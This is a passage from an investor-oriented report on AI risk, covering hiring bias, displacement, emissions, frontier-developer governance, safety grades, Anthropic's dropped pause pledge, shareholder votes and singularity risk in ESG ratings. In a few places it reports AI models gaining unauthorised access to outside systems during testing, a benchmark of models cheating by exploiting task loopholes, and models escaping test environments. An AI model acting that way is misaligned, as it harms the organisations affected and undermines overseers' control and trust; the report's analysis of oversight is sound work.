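If the tool had passed both groups at the same rate, 900 more people over 40 would have reached the next stage each year. A lawsuit covering three years, and so 2,700 people, would cost $54 million at $20,000 per person. If the chance of a lawsuit is 2% a year, the expected cost is about $1.1 million a year. At a discount rate of 8%, that lowers Marlow's value by $13.5 million, or about 0.7%. The 2,700 people lose their chance of an interview even if nobody sues.

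Any employer with a hiring tool could calculate impact ratios, and analysts could compare them between companies. New York City already requires employers that use automated hiring tools to publish a yearly independent audit with impact ratios for sex, race and ethnicity. The law does not require a ratio for age, so an employer could comply without revealing age discrimination of the kind alleged in the Workday case. Amundi also notes that federal enforcement against discrimination has shrunk, and that states such as California and New York now do most of it.

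### Displacement, monitoring and data workers

Companies repeatedly told Alphinity and CSIRO that AI would support their workers rather than replace them. That may prove true for many of them. Amundi cites a study of 5,172 customer support agents whose productivity rose by 15% on average when they began using AI, with the largest gains among the less experienced.

Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen (2025), whose study Amundi cites, found that employment of US workers aged 22 to 25 in the occupations most exposed to AI fell by 16% in relative terms between late 2022 and September 2025. Employment of older workers in the same occupations grew by 6% to 9%. Amundi sees a slow risk to companies that stop hiring beginners, since they may later lack experienced people to supervise their AI.

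Most listed companies report their total number of employees, but that total may change little even when entry-level hiring falls sharply. Suppose a company's call centre shrinks from 1,000 staff to 800 over two years, while the number of people it hires into their first job falls from 200 a year to 60. The company's total headcount drops by about 3%, call-centre headcount by 20% and entry-level hiring by 70%. Entry-level hiring in the jobs most exposed to AI would be a better figure to compare, provided companies in an industry agreed on which jobs to include. Companies disclose more about the benefits of AI. Morgan Stanley found that 24% of S&P 500 companies mentioned at least one measurable benefit at an investor event in the second quarter of 2026, up from 14% a year earlier.

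Monitoring affects people who keep their jobs. A European Parliament study cited by Amundi estimates that algorithmic management, meaning software that assigns shifts, measures performance or influences pay and dismissal, already reaches 42.3% of EU workers. For Marlow, the analyst should ask whether the call-centre scores affect bonuses, whether staff can see and challenge them, and how many challenges succeed. If none succeed, either the scores are very accurate or nobody seriously reviews the challenges, and a few sample cases should show which.

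Outsourced data workers are the easiest to overlook. They label the examples from which AI models learn, and content moderators do similar work when developers use their decisions to train safety filters. Amundi reports that pay for some of this work has fallen below $2 an hour. A developer may hire an outsourcing firm that uses a labour platform, which treats the workers as independent contractors. Each layer makes it harder to tell who is responsible for working conditions. Amundi directs most of its questions about this to developers and platforms. But if Marlow pays a contractor to label photographs of damaged houses, the analyst should ask whether Marlow's labour standards apply to subcontractors as well as the direct supplier.

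| Topic | What companies tend to offer | What would allow a comparison |
|---|---|---|
| Privacy | policies and certificates | breaches reported to regulators per million customers |
| Discrimination | a statement that they test for bias | impact ratios by tool and group |
| Displacement | total headcount, money spent on training | entry-level hires in exposed jobs |
| Monitoring | a statement that humans decide | share of staff scored, share of challenges that succeed |
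| Outsourced data work | a code of conduct for suppliers | lowest hourly pay relative to the local living wage |
| Resources | company-wide emissions | electricity and water use at each site |

Some of the framework's own metrics would fail this test. Alphinity and CSIRO suggest counting AI incidents and complaints, but a company that looks harder for them will find more.

### Power, water and emissions

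Only 1% of the executives in Morgan Stanley's survey expect environmental risk to be the most serious risk from their own use of AI in two to three years. That is reasonable for a company like Marlow, whose AI runs in someone else's data centre. Emissions from the electricity count among those of its suppliers, and the analyst can only ask whether Marlow has requested the figures.

Data-centre owners need closer attention. Abrams reports that Google's disclosures suggest its emissions have risen about 51% since 2019, with AI's energy demand a main cause. Google now calls its 2030 net zero goal a "moonshot". Abrams also cites Bloomberg's finding that about two thirds of the data centres built or in development since 2022 are in regions short of water.

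A company-wide total doesn't show where the burden falls, so Amundi asks for figures by site. These can be hard to obtain. Amundi cites 2026 reporting that Microsoft and Google were withholding data on energy use in the Netherlands despite EU transparency rules. It also cites an estimate that about a quarter of the 140 large projects due by 2030 have not disclosed how they will get their power.

When comparing emissions, the analyst should check how each company counts those from electricity. Under the location-based method, a company uses the average emissions of the local grid. Under the market-based method, it can subtract the clean power it has contracted to buy, so two companies with identical data centres can report very different totals.

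### How the assessment goes wrong

A company can have excellent AI policies and not follow them. Alphinity and CSIRO repeatedly found companies that had a responsible AI framework but found little evidence that they used it. Amundi reports that, of 200 large technology companies, 38% had published AI principles but only 24 (12%) explained how they governed AI internally. None showed that it had fully assessed the effects of its AI on human rights.

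The best way to detect an unused policy is to ask the company for an example of something the policy changed, such as a system it delayed or withdrew, with the date and the reason. A company that has used AI for years and cannot give an example probably has a policy that nobody enforces. Staff use of unapproved tools is another sign. Amundi cites a survey by MIT's Project NANDA in which workers at more than 90% of companies used personal AI tools for their jobs, while fewer than 40% of the companies had bought official subscriptions. If Marlow's employees use many more AI tools than its approved list includes, the policy covers only part of the company's AI use.

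A company may not know the risks in the AI it buys from suppliers. Many of the companies that spoke to Alphinity and CSIRO had not considered managing AI risk through purchasing, and 45% of the executives in Morgan Stanley's survey said that suppliers' lack of transparency or engagement made AI harder to govern. Analysts can spot this problem when a company answers a question about its own results by naming its supplier. If Marlow responds to a request for impact ratios by saying that a respected firm makes its hiring tool, Marlow has probably never calculated the ratios.

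A supplier can also change a tool after the company has tested it. According to OECD research cited by Amundi, over 60% of updates by 143 major providers of AI models could increase systemic risk, and just under 5% focused on safety and security. The analyst should therefore ask when the company last tested the tool and whether the supplier has updated the model since.

Most of the evidence comes from the company, which wants to look good. In Morgan Stanley's survey, 46% of executives said their board or executive committee had a fully established role in governing AI, whereas ISS found that 8% of US companies disclosed board oversight of AI. The figures are not directly comparable, because Morgan Stanley surveyed only executives involved in AI governance, at larger companies worldwide. Even so, an analyst who relied on interviews would get a much more favourable picture than one who relied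 on public documents.

Analysts can identify unreliable answers by checking them against outside sources. Henderson and Smith report that investors now use AI to compare companies' disclosures with job advertisements and employee reviews. An insurer that says its staff make every decision but advertises for engineers to automate claims would need to explain the discrepancy. Norges Bank Investment Management has used large language models since 2025 to search public information about every company that enters its share portfolio for links to forced labour, corruption or fraud. The fund said, according to RTÉ, that in several cases it had sold the shares before other investors reacted. The same method could find complaints about AI tools that a company's register omits.

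### Whether high scores predict fewer incidents

Lee and colleagues report no test of whether companies that score well go on to have fewer AI incidents. They tested whether investors found the framework clear and usable, through workshops and months of revision with the investors on their team. Within a week of its release, more than 1,000 people had downloaded the report and about 100 had downloaded the templates, but downloads are not evidence that the scores are accurate. Until someone tests whether the scores predict incidents, a high score is best read as a sign that a company is organised and open.

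The closest evidence is Ceccarelli and Wang's finding, described earlier, that companies with better MSCI scores were slightly less likely to suffer a cyberattack or data breach, but those scores cover far more than AI.

A proper test of whether scores predict incidents would need many companies and several years. Suppose 500 companies with strong scores each have a 1% yearly chance of a serious AI incident, and 500 with weak scores have a 2% chance. After one year, the expected totals would be about 5 incidents in the strong group and 10 in the weak one, a gap that could easily be luck. After five years they would be about 25 and 50, a gap that luck alone would rarely produce.

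The researcher would also have to count AI incidents from court records, regulators and news reports, because companies that score well disclose more of their own incidents. Outside records still cover few incidents. Amundi cites Stanford's AI Index, which documented 362 in 2025, up from 233 in 2024.

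## Assessing and engaging the developers of the most capable models

The procedure in the last section suits a company like Marlow, which buys most of its AI. It is of little use for assessing the safety of a frontier developer, whose models could do great damage even if the company followed every rule on bias and privacy. Angelo Calvello, a consultant and pension fund trustee, argues that most investors have not noticed the difference.

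### Calvello's argument and fiduciary duty

*The AI Diligence Question Every Asset Owner Should Be Asking* (Calvello, 2026) separates "Responsible AI" from AI safety. Responsible AI concerns whether companies build and use a system fairly and legally, and investors already have working groups and engagement programmes for it. AI safety concerns whether the system will do what its developers want under attack, in unusual situations or as it becomes more capable, and whether anyone would notice if it did not. Calvello calls frontier AI risk "a different risk entirely" and says it is "currently unpriced".

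The distinction is sound, but some governance practices help with both. A company that cannot keep a register of complaints about a hiring tool will probably struggle to track more unusual failures.

Calvello's boldest claim is that failing to ask about frontier AI risk may breach fiduciary duty. A fiduciary manages money for someone else, as a pension trustee does for a fund's members, and owes them loyalty and care. Under the prudent investor rule in US trust law, care means investing as a prudent person would and making a reasonable effort to check the relevant facts. Courts judge the decision on what the trustee could have known at the time. *From Prudent Man to Prudent Machine* explains that they also look at the whole portfolio, so a trustee can lose money on one risky share without having done anything wrong. (Federal law sets a similar standard for private-sector pension plans, and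 state law governs public ones.)

### Whether the risk is unpriced and foreseeable

Calvello's evidence that the risk is unpriced is that few asset owners appear to ask about it. But investors can mark down a share without asking the company anything, and they can also question it at length, be reassured and pay full price. The lack of questions shows that any discount is guesswork and therefore likely to be wrong, but not whether it is too large or too small.

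The claim that the risk is foreseeable is stronger. In law, a harm is generally foreseeable if a reasonable person would expect that kind of harm, even without knowing its date or odds. In July 2026 OpenAI and Anthropic each disclosed that their models had gained unauthorised access to outside organisations' systems during testing, and some of the victims learned of it only from the developer. Calvello also cites a petition in which more than 1,300 employees of frontier developers warned that AI could advance faster than anyone's ability to control it. After these disclosures and warnings, a trustee could hardly call a costly accident unforeseeable. The duty to ask has most force for accidents that a fund's members would survive and that would cost them money, because no investment decision would protect them from extinction.

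The size of a stake also affects how much study it warrants. CNA's *NYC Comptroller Levine urges Anthropic to pause US IPO* reported that New York City's public pension funds, with over $325 billion in assets, had $7 million of exposure to Anthropic before it listed, or about 0.002% of the total. If the funds return 7% a year, they earn that much in about three hours, so a court would be unlikely to fault the trustees for not studying the stake.

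The argument works better for a fund's total exposure to AI, since an accident at one developer could also hurt its rivals, chip suppliers and cloud companies. Chief Investment Officer's *How to Responsibly Address AI in Your Portfolio* describes AI as a "system-level" risk, one that large investors cannot diversify away because they own part of nearly everything. The law has no settled answer to the question that Universal Asset Owners' newsletter, *UAO Fiduciary*, posed in June 2026: "what is duty when you can't diversify away from the system you own?"

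Trustees who never asked would also have a decent defence. Courts compare them with other prudent investors, and by Calvello's own account few of those ask. Anyone suing them would normally have to show that asking would have changed a decision and prevented a loss. Calvello is therefore right to say "may" rather than "does". The practical case for asking is easier to make, because asking takes little effort.

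### Questions for a frontier developer

Calvello suggests asking who outside the company can verify its controls, how quickly anyone would detect a failure, and who has the authority to halt deployment. An analyst can decide in advance what would count as a good answer to each question.

| Question | Weak answer | Useful answer |
|---|---|---|
| Who outside the company checks its safety controls? | "We work with external experts" | The evaluator's name, its level of access, and whether it can publish bad results |
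| Who can halt a release? | "Safety is everyone's job" | A named body, whether the chief executive can overrule it, and when it last used the power |
| Who learns about an incident, and when? | "We are committed to transparency" | A definition, a deadline and a list of recipients |
| Which test results trigger which safeguards? | "We act if risks become significant" | A measurable threshold, with dated records of every change |

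**Outside verification.** Most public evidence about a model's safety comes from its developer, usually in a system card, a document published with a new model that describes the tests and their results. Anthropic went further in October 2026 by giving METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, "employee-level access" to assess its risks, according to the Chinese financial site 金融界 (2026). The month before, Sam Altman of OpenAI and Elon Musk, whose SpaceX owns xAI, had backed Dario Amodei's proposal to put outside auditors in the leading labs. An evaluator who can see internal systems can learn much more than one who can only send questions to a finished model. An investor still needs to know who chooses the evaluator and whether Anthropic can stop it from publishing.

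Independent tests are a useful check on system cards. iAfrica's *New Independent Tracker Finds Wide Safety Gaps Between AI Models* describes a tracker that Gray Swan, an AI safety start-up, launched in December 2026. One of its 17 benchmarks measures how often a model cheats by exploiting loopholes in a task. OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra did so 0.8% of the time, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 4.1%, xAI's Grok 4.7 50.9% and Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash 62.8%. Gaps this wide are informative, but Google's larger Gemini 4 models did best on a separate test of resistance to hidden malicious instructions, so an analyst should not judge a developer by one model or one test. The tracker also does not measure how well a company guards its unreleased models.

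**Authority to halt a release.** The *AI Safety Index* (2026), from the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns to reduce large-scale risks from AI, compares developers' practices. It recommends that OpenAI end its leaders' power to override the company's Safety Advisory Group. It found no clear answer on which body at Google DeepMind could stop a deployment without the executives' agreement. xAI had no procedure linking dangerous test results to decisions about release. The best evidence that such an authority works is a dated example of its use. Anthropic's delay to pre-training, disclosed in November, may be one, and an analyst should ask who ordered it and on what evidence.

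**Incident reporting.** California has required large frontier developers to report critical safety incidents to the state since January 2026, but does not pass those reports on to investors. The new US Congress may also have enough support to require companies to report incidents to Congress, according to Wiblin's *A plan for how the new Congress saves us from AI disaster*. For now, investors depend mainly on what developers choose to publish. US securities rules generally prevent a listed company from privately telling one analyst about a material incident, so the analyst should ask about the reporting procedure rather than undisclosed events.

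**Thresholds.** A safety framework is a developer's published account of which dangerous abilities it tests for and what it will do if it finds them. An outsider could check a threshold such as "half of untrained testers completed this step with the model's help", whereas "the model provides meaningful assistance" leaves the decision to the company. According to *The Trillion-Dollar Pause*, SaferAI, which grades developers' risk management, cut Anthropic's score from 2.2 to 1.9 in October 2024 because the company had replaced measurable thresholds with vaguer ones. SaferAI cut the score again, to 1.7, a year later. Comparing dated versions of a framework shows more than reading the latest one, as with risk factors in annual reports.

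### What the safety grades can show

The Future of Life Institute's July 2026 index is the broadest public comparison of AI developers. Seven AI and governance experts graded nine companies using 37 indicators in six areas. On a scale where an A is worth 4.0, Anthropic scored 2.66 (C+), OpenAI 2.28 (C) and Google DeepMind 2.01 (C). Meta came fourth, and xAI, DeepSeek and Mistral failed. No company scored above C− for "existential safety", which covers preparations for the worst outcomes.

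Small gaps between these grades mean little. The institute publishes only the average of the experts' grades, and each expert decides how to weight the evidence. If individual grades typically differ from the average by 0.7, the average of seven grades has a margin of error of about 0.26, and the gap between two companies has one of about 0.37. The gap between Anthropic and OpenAI was 0.38. The margin for the gap would be smaller if strict experts were equally strict with both companies. The gap between Anthropic and a company with a failing grade is much more reliable.

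The grades also combine document quality with test results. According to eWEEK's *No Major AI Lab Tops C+ in 2026 AI Safety Index* (2026), they do not certify how safely a model performs in use. The institute stopped collecting evidence on 3 June, so the grades predate both the July incidents and METR's new access. An analyst can use the grades to decide what to ask each company, but should hesitate to put them into a valuation.

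### Anthropic's pause commitment

In its 2023 Responsible Scaling Policy, Anthropic promised not to train or release models above certain levels of risk without the required protections. Exame's *'A Anthropic não é uma empresa de IA segura'* (2026) explains that this could have forced the company to pause even if its competitors carried on. Anthropic dropped that unilateral commitment on 24 February 2026. *The Trillion-Dollar Pause* reports that the new policy contains a roadmap of non-binding goals, regular risk reports and, in some cases, outside expert review. Anthropic raised $30 billion the same month, at a valuation of $380 billion.

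OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta have also weakened or dropped such pledges, according to the Future of Life Institute, and some now make them depend on what competitors do. A serious argument for the change is that a company that pauses alone may lose its customers to a less careful rival. But a promise to pause meant something to investors because the company was accepting that risk.

Dropping the commitment raises the value of the shares by avoiding pauses and lowers it by making an accident more likely. Suppose that a developer earns 100 a year, that its discount rate is 8%, and that the commitment carried a 10% yearly chance of a pause costing half a year's profit. Dropping it saves 5 a year on average and raises the company's value from 1,187.5 to 1,250. If dropping it also raises the yearly chance of an accident that destroys the company by 0.42 percentage points, the gain disappears.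 Shareholders gain if the added danger is smaller than that, even if the public does not. A rise in the share price after such a change would therefore not be evidence that the company had become safer.

On 18 November 2026, the day before Anthropic listed, critics declared in *The MisAnthropic Statement* that "Anthropic is not a safe AI company" and accused it of using its reputation for safety to win over investors while weakening its pledges. Constantin (2026) reported in *‘Not a safe AI company’* that the Center for AI Safety, a non-profit, organised the statement. The signatories included the computer scientist Judea Pearl, the economist Oliver Hart and Guillaume Verdon, who founded a movement to build AI as fast as possible.

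Two of the charges are easy to check. Anthropic did drop its commitment to pause, and Mint's *Anthropic is not a safe AI company?* reports that the company's share filing described a "virtuous cycle" in which each Claude model helps build the next. The signatories also accused Anthropic of lobbying for self-serving regulation, and the Center for AI Safety alleged that it had tried to weaken AI bills in California and New York. An analyst could test that claim against the company's letters to legislators. The statement contains no new evidence about how Anthropic's models behave.

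Anthropic did not immediately respond to a request for comment from The National, which reported the dispute in *Anthropic IPO not worth 'risking lives of loved ones', petitioners say* (2026). The closest thing to a reply is in Anthropic's prospectus. According to the Dubai newspaper Al Bayan, the company told investors it might slow or stop development if it concluded that the risks of continuing exceeded the available safeguards. In 2023 it had said it would have to stop. An analyst should ask who would decide to slow or stop and what evidence would be enough.

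Max Tegmark, who chairs the Future of Life Institute, signed the statement although the institute ranks Anthropic first. These positions are consistent, since the best company in a weak group can still be unsafe. ESG ratings that grade companies against their industry cannot show whether the best one is safe.

### Who controls a developer

A developer's legal form affects whether anyone can make it put safety before profit. Anthropic is a public benefit corporation, so its directors must weigh a stated public purpose against shareholders' interests. Axios' *Anthropic IPO storylines to watch* gives that purpose as "responsible development and maintenance of advanced AI for the long-term benefit of humanity", and suggests that some investors may pay less for the shares because of it.

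The duty is hard to enforce. Under Delaware law, only shareholders can sue over how the directors strike the balance, and in a listed company they need to hold 2% of the shares or $2 million worth, whichever is less. Someone harmed by the company's models could not sue on that ground. The directors also have wide discretion, so the legal form allows them to sacrifice profit for safety but does little to make them do it.

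Anthropic also has a Long-Term Benefit Trust, an independent group that can elect a majority of the board even after the listing. The trust can therefore enforce the company's public purpose without depending on the share price, but investors cannot replace the directors it elects. New York City's comptroller, Mark Levine, who oversees the city's pension funds, pressed Anthropic before its listing on both safety and shareholders' rights. These demands can conflict because stronger rights would also help shareholders who want the company to take more risks. An analyst should ask who chooses the trustees, whether shareholders can change the trust's powers, and what safety information the trustees see before a release.

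Founders control two other large developers. Glass Lewis' *A Look at 2026 Big Tech Shareholder Proposals* (2026) reports that the founders hold 60.8% of the votes at Meta and 52.9% at Alphabet but less than 20% of either company's economic value, because their special shares carry ten votes each. This control lets a founder put safety ahead of quick profits, but it also lets a founder who doesn't worry about safety ignore other shareholders. In May 2026, pension funds with over $1 trillion in combined assets objected to the structure that SpaceX reportedly planned for its listing, warning that it would be the most management-friendly that any company had brought to US markets at that scale (NYC Comptroller, 2026).

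| Form of control | Who can put safety first | What could go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Public benefit corporation | Directors | They can give the purpose little weight |
| Trust that elects directors | Trustees | They may lack information or never use their power |
| Founder control | One or two people | Nobody else can overrule them |

OpenAI, which CNA expects to list in 2027, combines the first two forms, with a non-profit foundation in the trust's place.

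### Shareholder proposals from 2022 to 2026

Under the SEC's Rule 14a-8, an investor who has held at least $2,000 of a listed developer's shares for three years can submit a proposal for a vote at its annual meeting. Most proposals are advisory, so the board can ignore even one that wins a majority. The company can also leave a proposal off the ballot on certain grounds, for instance that it concerns ordinary business.

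Until recently, companies usually asked SEC staff whether they agreed with excluding a shareholder proposal. In November 2025 the staff largely stopped answering for the 2026 season, citing a shortage of resources after a government shutdown. EIN Presswire's *The 2026 Proxy Season* (2026) reports that submissions fell from 951 to about 789. Companies must still notify the SEC, but they now mostly decide for themselves, and a shareholder who disagrees may have to go to court.

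Amazon shows the difference this can make. In 2025 it asked to exclude 12 shareholder proposals. SEC staff agreed on five, shareholders withdrew three, and the other four reached a vote. In 2026 Amazon gave notice that it would exclude seven, and none reached a vote.

Between 2022 and 2025, AI-related shareholder proposals covered subjects such as child safety, targeted advertising, discrimination, water use, weapons and the use of people's data, according to EIN Presswire's *A Look at AI-Related Shareholder Proposals at U.S. Companies, 2022-2025*. Media companies such as Netflix and Paramount received several in 2024, after the Hollywood strikes. By 2025 most went to technology companies, including Apple and IBM. Walmart and the Southern Company, a power utility, received proposals on jobs and data-centre costs in 2026. The listed topics do not include loss of control over AI models, so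 votes to date provide little evidence of what investors think of frontier AI risk.

The following proposals went to a vote at the largest companies. All of them failed.

| Company | Request | 2025 | 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon | Report on meeting emissions targets despite AI's energy use | 20.1% | 18.4% |
| Alphabet | Report on oversight of data used to train AI | 12.4% | 12.3% |
| Meta | Report on oversight of data used to train AI | 9.9% | 10.2% |
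| Alphabet | Report on AI and human rights in advertising | 14.3% | no vote |
| Alphabet | Report on AI-generated misinformation | no vote | 9.3% |
| Alphabet | Make the audit committee responsible for AI | no vote | 3.7% |
| Alphabet | Report on water use in AI development | no vote | 1.5% |

Smaller votes had the same result. An AI proposal at IBM received 2.4% of the vote, according to Boardroom Alpha's *2026 Proxy Season Scorecard* (2026). Shopify's shareholders rejected a responsible AI proposal after the board called it a "solution in search of a problem", according to McLauchlan's *Shopify shareholders vote down responsible AI proposal* (2026).

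Average support for AI proposals at Alphabet, Amazon and Meta fell from 21.4% in 2024 to 9.8% in 2025 and 7.6% in 2026. *Shareholder support rebounds even as proxy proposals hit new low* (Randall, 2026) reports that support for proposals of all kinds at US companies averaged 27.9% in 2026. But support for the three AI proposals that came back for a second vote barely changed, and one of them gained support, so much of the latest fall in the average must come from new and less popular requests. A proposal for an AI advisory council of workers at Amazon received 0.001%.

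A defeated proposal can still have an effect. Alphabet created a Risk and Compliance Committee in October 2025 and later cited it as a reason to reject the proposal on its audit committee. *Alphabet's 2026 annual meeting* (2026) credits that proposal with prompting the company to act before the vote, though the timing alone does not prove it.

### Reading a vote that insiders control

Published results of shareholder votes understate outside support at companies that founders control. Suppose everyone votes, and insiders with 61% of the votes oppose a proposal. Outsiders hold the other 39%, so that is the most support the proposal can receive. If it receives 20%, the company will report a heavy defeat, even though about 51% of outside votes (20/39) were in favour.

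The real figure is often higher, because insiders nearly always vote and some outsiders do not. If outsiders leave a tenth of all votes unused, insiders cast 61 of every 90 votes. A 20% result then represents 18 of the outsiders' 29 votes, or 62%.

*Alphabet's 2026 annual meeting* applies a similar correction to Alphabet, assuming that all the ten-vote shares opposed each shareholder proposal. Support for the report on training data rises from 12% to about 38%, and support for the proposal on the audit committee from 3.7% to about 12%. The correction can therefore reveal a sizeable minority, but neither proposal reaches a majority. The assumption may not hold for all the ten-vote shares, since some belong to people other than the founders, who might have voted differently.

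Insider votes also make it harder to bring a proposal back. A company can exclude a proposal that shareholders have voted on twice in five years if it received less than 15% in the latest vote. Alphabet's shareholders have now voted twice on the training-data proposal, which received about 12% the second time, so Alphabet could exclude it in 2027. (*Alphabet's 2026 annual meeting* concludes that the proposal meets the threshold, but that would be true only after a single vote, when the threshold is 5%.) The proposal would have needed about 47% of outside votes to reach 15% in 2026.

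### Dialogue, votes, exclusion and loans

Dialogue is the cheapest way for an investor to influence a developer, but its effect is the hardest to evaluate. In mid-October 2026 Levine wrote to Amodei asking Anthropic to delay its listing until it had dealt with its safety and governance risks. 24/7 Wall St.'s *Anthropic reaches out to NYC Comptroller ahead of its IPO* (2026) reported that the company then opened talks with him. Anthropic still listed five weeks later. It announced METR's access at about the same time as the letter, but Amodei had proposed outside auditors in September, so the letter probably wasn't the cause. An investor who wants to know whether dialogue works should record a specific request and a deadline before the first meeting.

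Investors can publicly show their disagreement by voting against the directors responsible for oversight, for example when they find shareholder proposals too narrow or the company leaves proposals off the ballot. John Hennessy, who chairs Alphabet's governance committee, won 85% of the vote in 2026, but only about 54% without the shares that carry ten votes each. Investors may have had many reasons for opposing him, so a fund should publish its reasons for voting against a director. Otherwise the company cannot tell whether the fund is protesting about AI or pay.

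Exclusion, or refusing to own a company's shares, lets a fund avoid losses that fall on that company alone, but a fund that sells its shares also loses its vote. Exclusion also puts little pressure on a popular developer. Anthropic's share sale was so heavily oversubscribed that if half the orders had disappeared, investors would still have ordered about three shares for every one on sale. Index funds usually cannot exclude a company. Evan LeFlore of Better Markets, a group that campaigns for financial regulation, said in Common Dreams' *Ahead of Anthropic IPO, Critics Warn of Potential Threat* that anyone with a broad index fund would probably own Anthropic within weeks.

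Lenders can set conditions that founders cannot outvote. A loan agreement could require a yearly outside safety audit and prompt notice of incidents, and let the lender demand repayment if the developer refused either. Calvello notes that no such standard condition exists. A small penalty would achieve little, since adding 0.05 percentage points to the interest on a $10 billion loan costs only $5 million a year. Lenders should not penalise the incidents themselves, because that would give developers a reason to hide them. Lenders have the most power just before they sign, and the least over companies like Alphabet, which earned $132 billion in 2025 and can pay for much of its AI investment itself.

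### Private stakes

Many pension funds own stakes in AI companies through private equity or venture capital funds. The pension fund is a limited partner, which supplies money, and the firm running the fund is the general partner, which chooses the companies and deals with them. Limited partners have no vote at the companies' shareholder meetings. Calvello points out that they receive only the information the general partner decides to share, and that almost nobody asks general partners whether they examined safety before investing.

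A limited partner has its best chance to negotiate before it commits its money. It can ask for a side letter, a separate agreement that gives one investor extra rights, requiring notice of serious AI incidents at any company in the fund. Once it has signed, it usually cannot withdraw for about ten years, whereas a shareholder in a listed company can sell the same day.

Calvello would also ask general partners about smaller companies that build advanced AI into their main product, since these can rarely afford security staff on OpenAI's scale. Useful questions include who is liable if the product harms a third party and whether the company has ever switched it off. General partners who cannot answer these questions for any company in their portfolio have probably never asked them.

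## Deciding whether singularity risk belongs in sustainability ratings

Singularity risk here means the chance that AI systems improve their successors so quickly that people lose control of them, or lose their livelihoods before governments can respond. Few investors will ever question a frontier AI developer themselves. Most rely on rating firms, whose grades already cover climate change and biodiversity, and some investors want the grades to cover singularity risk too. Because a singularity would be an event in the world economy and raters grade companies, they could only score how much a company adds to the risk or how badly it would suffer.

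### Five tests for a rated issue

Investors use ratings to choose between companies or to press them to improve. A topic helps with either only if it meets five conditions.

1. It is material. The issue could change the company's value, or the company could do significant harm through it.
2. It is attributable. An analyst can trace a share of the risk to a particular company.
3. It is measurable. Two analysts with the same evidence would reach similar scores.
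4. It differs between companies. If everyone gets the same score, the score cannot affect a choice.
5. It is changeable. The company can improve its score by doing something that reduces the risk.

### Climate change and biodiversity

Climate change does well on all five, mainly because a tonne of carbon dioxide warms the planet equally wherever it comes from. Analysts can therefore add up a company's emissions and compare the total with a rival's. Suppose two cement makers have equal sales, but one emits 5 million tonnes a year and the other 4 million. If the government charges 50 a tonne, the cleaner company pays 50 million less a year. The dirtier one can close the gap by changing its fuel.

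The ISSB's climate standard requires companies to disclose their emissions and to use scenario analysis, as S&P Global's *Where does the world stand on ISSB adoption?* (2026) explains. In a scenario analysis, a company works out how it would fare in several possible futures. If the carbon charge rose to 100 a tonne, one cement maker would pay 500 million and the other 400 million. An investor can see which company is more exposed without knowing how likely that rise is.

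Tonnes of emissions are an imperfect measure because one company's emissions also appear in the totals of its customers and suppliers, and no company can stop global warming alone. In November 2026 some of the world's largest pension funds, insurers and sovereign wealth funds described climate change as a growing threat to the financial system, according to Hedgeweek's *Pension funds warn climate change poses growing systemic risk to financial markets*. Raters already score climate change even though investors cannot diversify it away, so singularity risk should not be excluded from ratings just because it is systemic.

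Biodiversity has no common unit like the tonne used for carbon emissions. Taking a million litres from a full river may do no harm, but taking the same amount from a shrinking one may ruin the farms downstream. ISSB's staff paper *Location-specific information about nature-related risks and opportunities* (2026) gives the example of a company that cools its machinery with river water. If the river runs low, the company may have to stop work, and its neighbours may sue. Its exposure depends on which river it uses, even within one country.

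Investors told the ISSB's staff that company reports largely lack this kind of local information and that what exists is hard to compare. Many investors instead use industry averages from data providers, which may not describe a company's own sites. In a March 2026 staff survey of 79 investors, many said that national figures are often too coarse and that no single level of detail suits every company.

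The ISSB published its draft on nature on 22 October 2026. According to KPMG, companies would report by site where a national total would hide the risk, disclose the amount and percentage of their assets or activities that are vulnerable, and test their strategy against scenarios. A company could ignore all of this and still comply with the ISSB's standards, because the draft is a "practice statement". ISSB (2026) chose that form to avoid disruption while countries are still adopting the existing standards. Legal 500's *Global Sustainability & ESG Insights* (2026) notes that governments could make it compulsory, and that the board is asking whether to issue it as a full standard. The consultation closes on 19 February 2027.

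Companies are far from meeting the draft. The Business Times' *Fewer than a third of big Asia-Pacific companies use key nature disclosure* (2026) describes a study of 700 large companies, of which 82% mentioned nature in their reports. Only 17% disclosed metrics for managing the risks, and 8% explained how their strategy would hold up under different scenarios. Nature was a medium or high priority for 19% of the companies, compared with 72% for climate change. Companies and investors had no common measures of the state of nature until 13 October 2026, when the Nature Positive Initiative launched a set of indicators.

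MSCI has scored land use and water for years despite poor data, so poor data alone should not keep singularity risk out of sustainability ratings.

### A singularity under the same tests

Part of singularity risk is financially material. The ISSB divides nature-related risk into physical risk, such as a river drying up, and transition risk, such as a new law to protect it. For AI, the equivalents are an accident and the public's response to it, and both could cost companies money long before anything like a singularity. The Bank of England's *Financial Stability Report* (July 2026) found that rapid advances in frontier AI had already increased the risks to financial stability from cyberattacks and system failures. Extinction has no meaningful price, as the section on AI shares explained, but an investor who cares about harm to the public can take the risk into account without one.

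Attributing the risk to individual companies is harder. Suppose each of five developers has an independent 1% chance a year of causing a catastrophe. Together they create an annual risk of 4.9%. If one closed, the total would drop to 3.9%, so an analyst could attribute about one percentage point to it. But if its researchers and customers moved to the other four, and those four then rushed their work, the total might not drop at all. Nobody knows which case is closer to the truth. A cement maker that closes also loses customers to rivals, but analysts can measure the rivals' emissions.

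Analysts have no unit for measuring singularity risk itself, but they can measure some of its precursors, such as the share of AI research that models do without human review, or how often models escape test environments. Two analysts could agree on all these figures and still differ tenfold in their estimates of the chance of a catastrophe.

The thousands of rated companies outside the AI industry barely differ on singularity risk, because they add almost nothing to it and would suffer from it in much the same way. The few frontier developers do differ, as the Future of Life Institute's grades suggest.

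A developer can also change its own controls, for instance by giving an outside evaluator the power to publish bad results, but it cannot end the race between developers on its own. A supermarket chain can do almost nothing about a developer's controls or the race.

| Test | Climate change | Biodiversity | Singularity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Material | Yes: carbon costs, floods, damage to others | Yes, where a site depends on nature or harms it | Yes for harm to the public and for disasters that people survive |
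| Attributable | Mostly, with double counting in supply chains | Yes at a company's own sites, poorly in its supply chain | Loosely, and only to frontier developers |
| Measurable | Tonnes, plus scenarios | Partly, site by site | Precursors only |
| Differs between companies | Yes, even within an industry | Yes, by location | Hardly at all outside the developers |
| Changeable | Yes, for its own emissions | Yes, by moving or using less | Developers can change their controls but not the race |

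For an ordinary company, singularity risk fails at least three of the five tests. How well a frontier developer controls models that help build their successors is a narrower topic, and it comes close to passing all five.

### The case for including it

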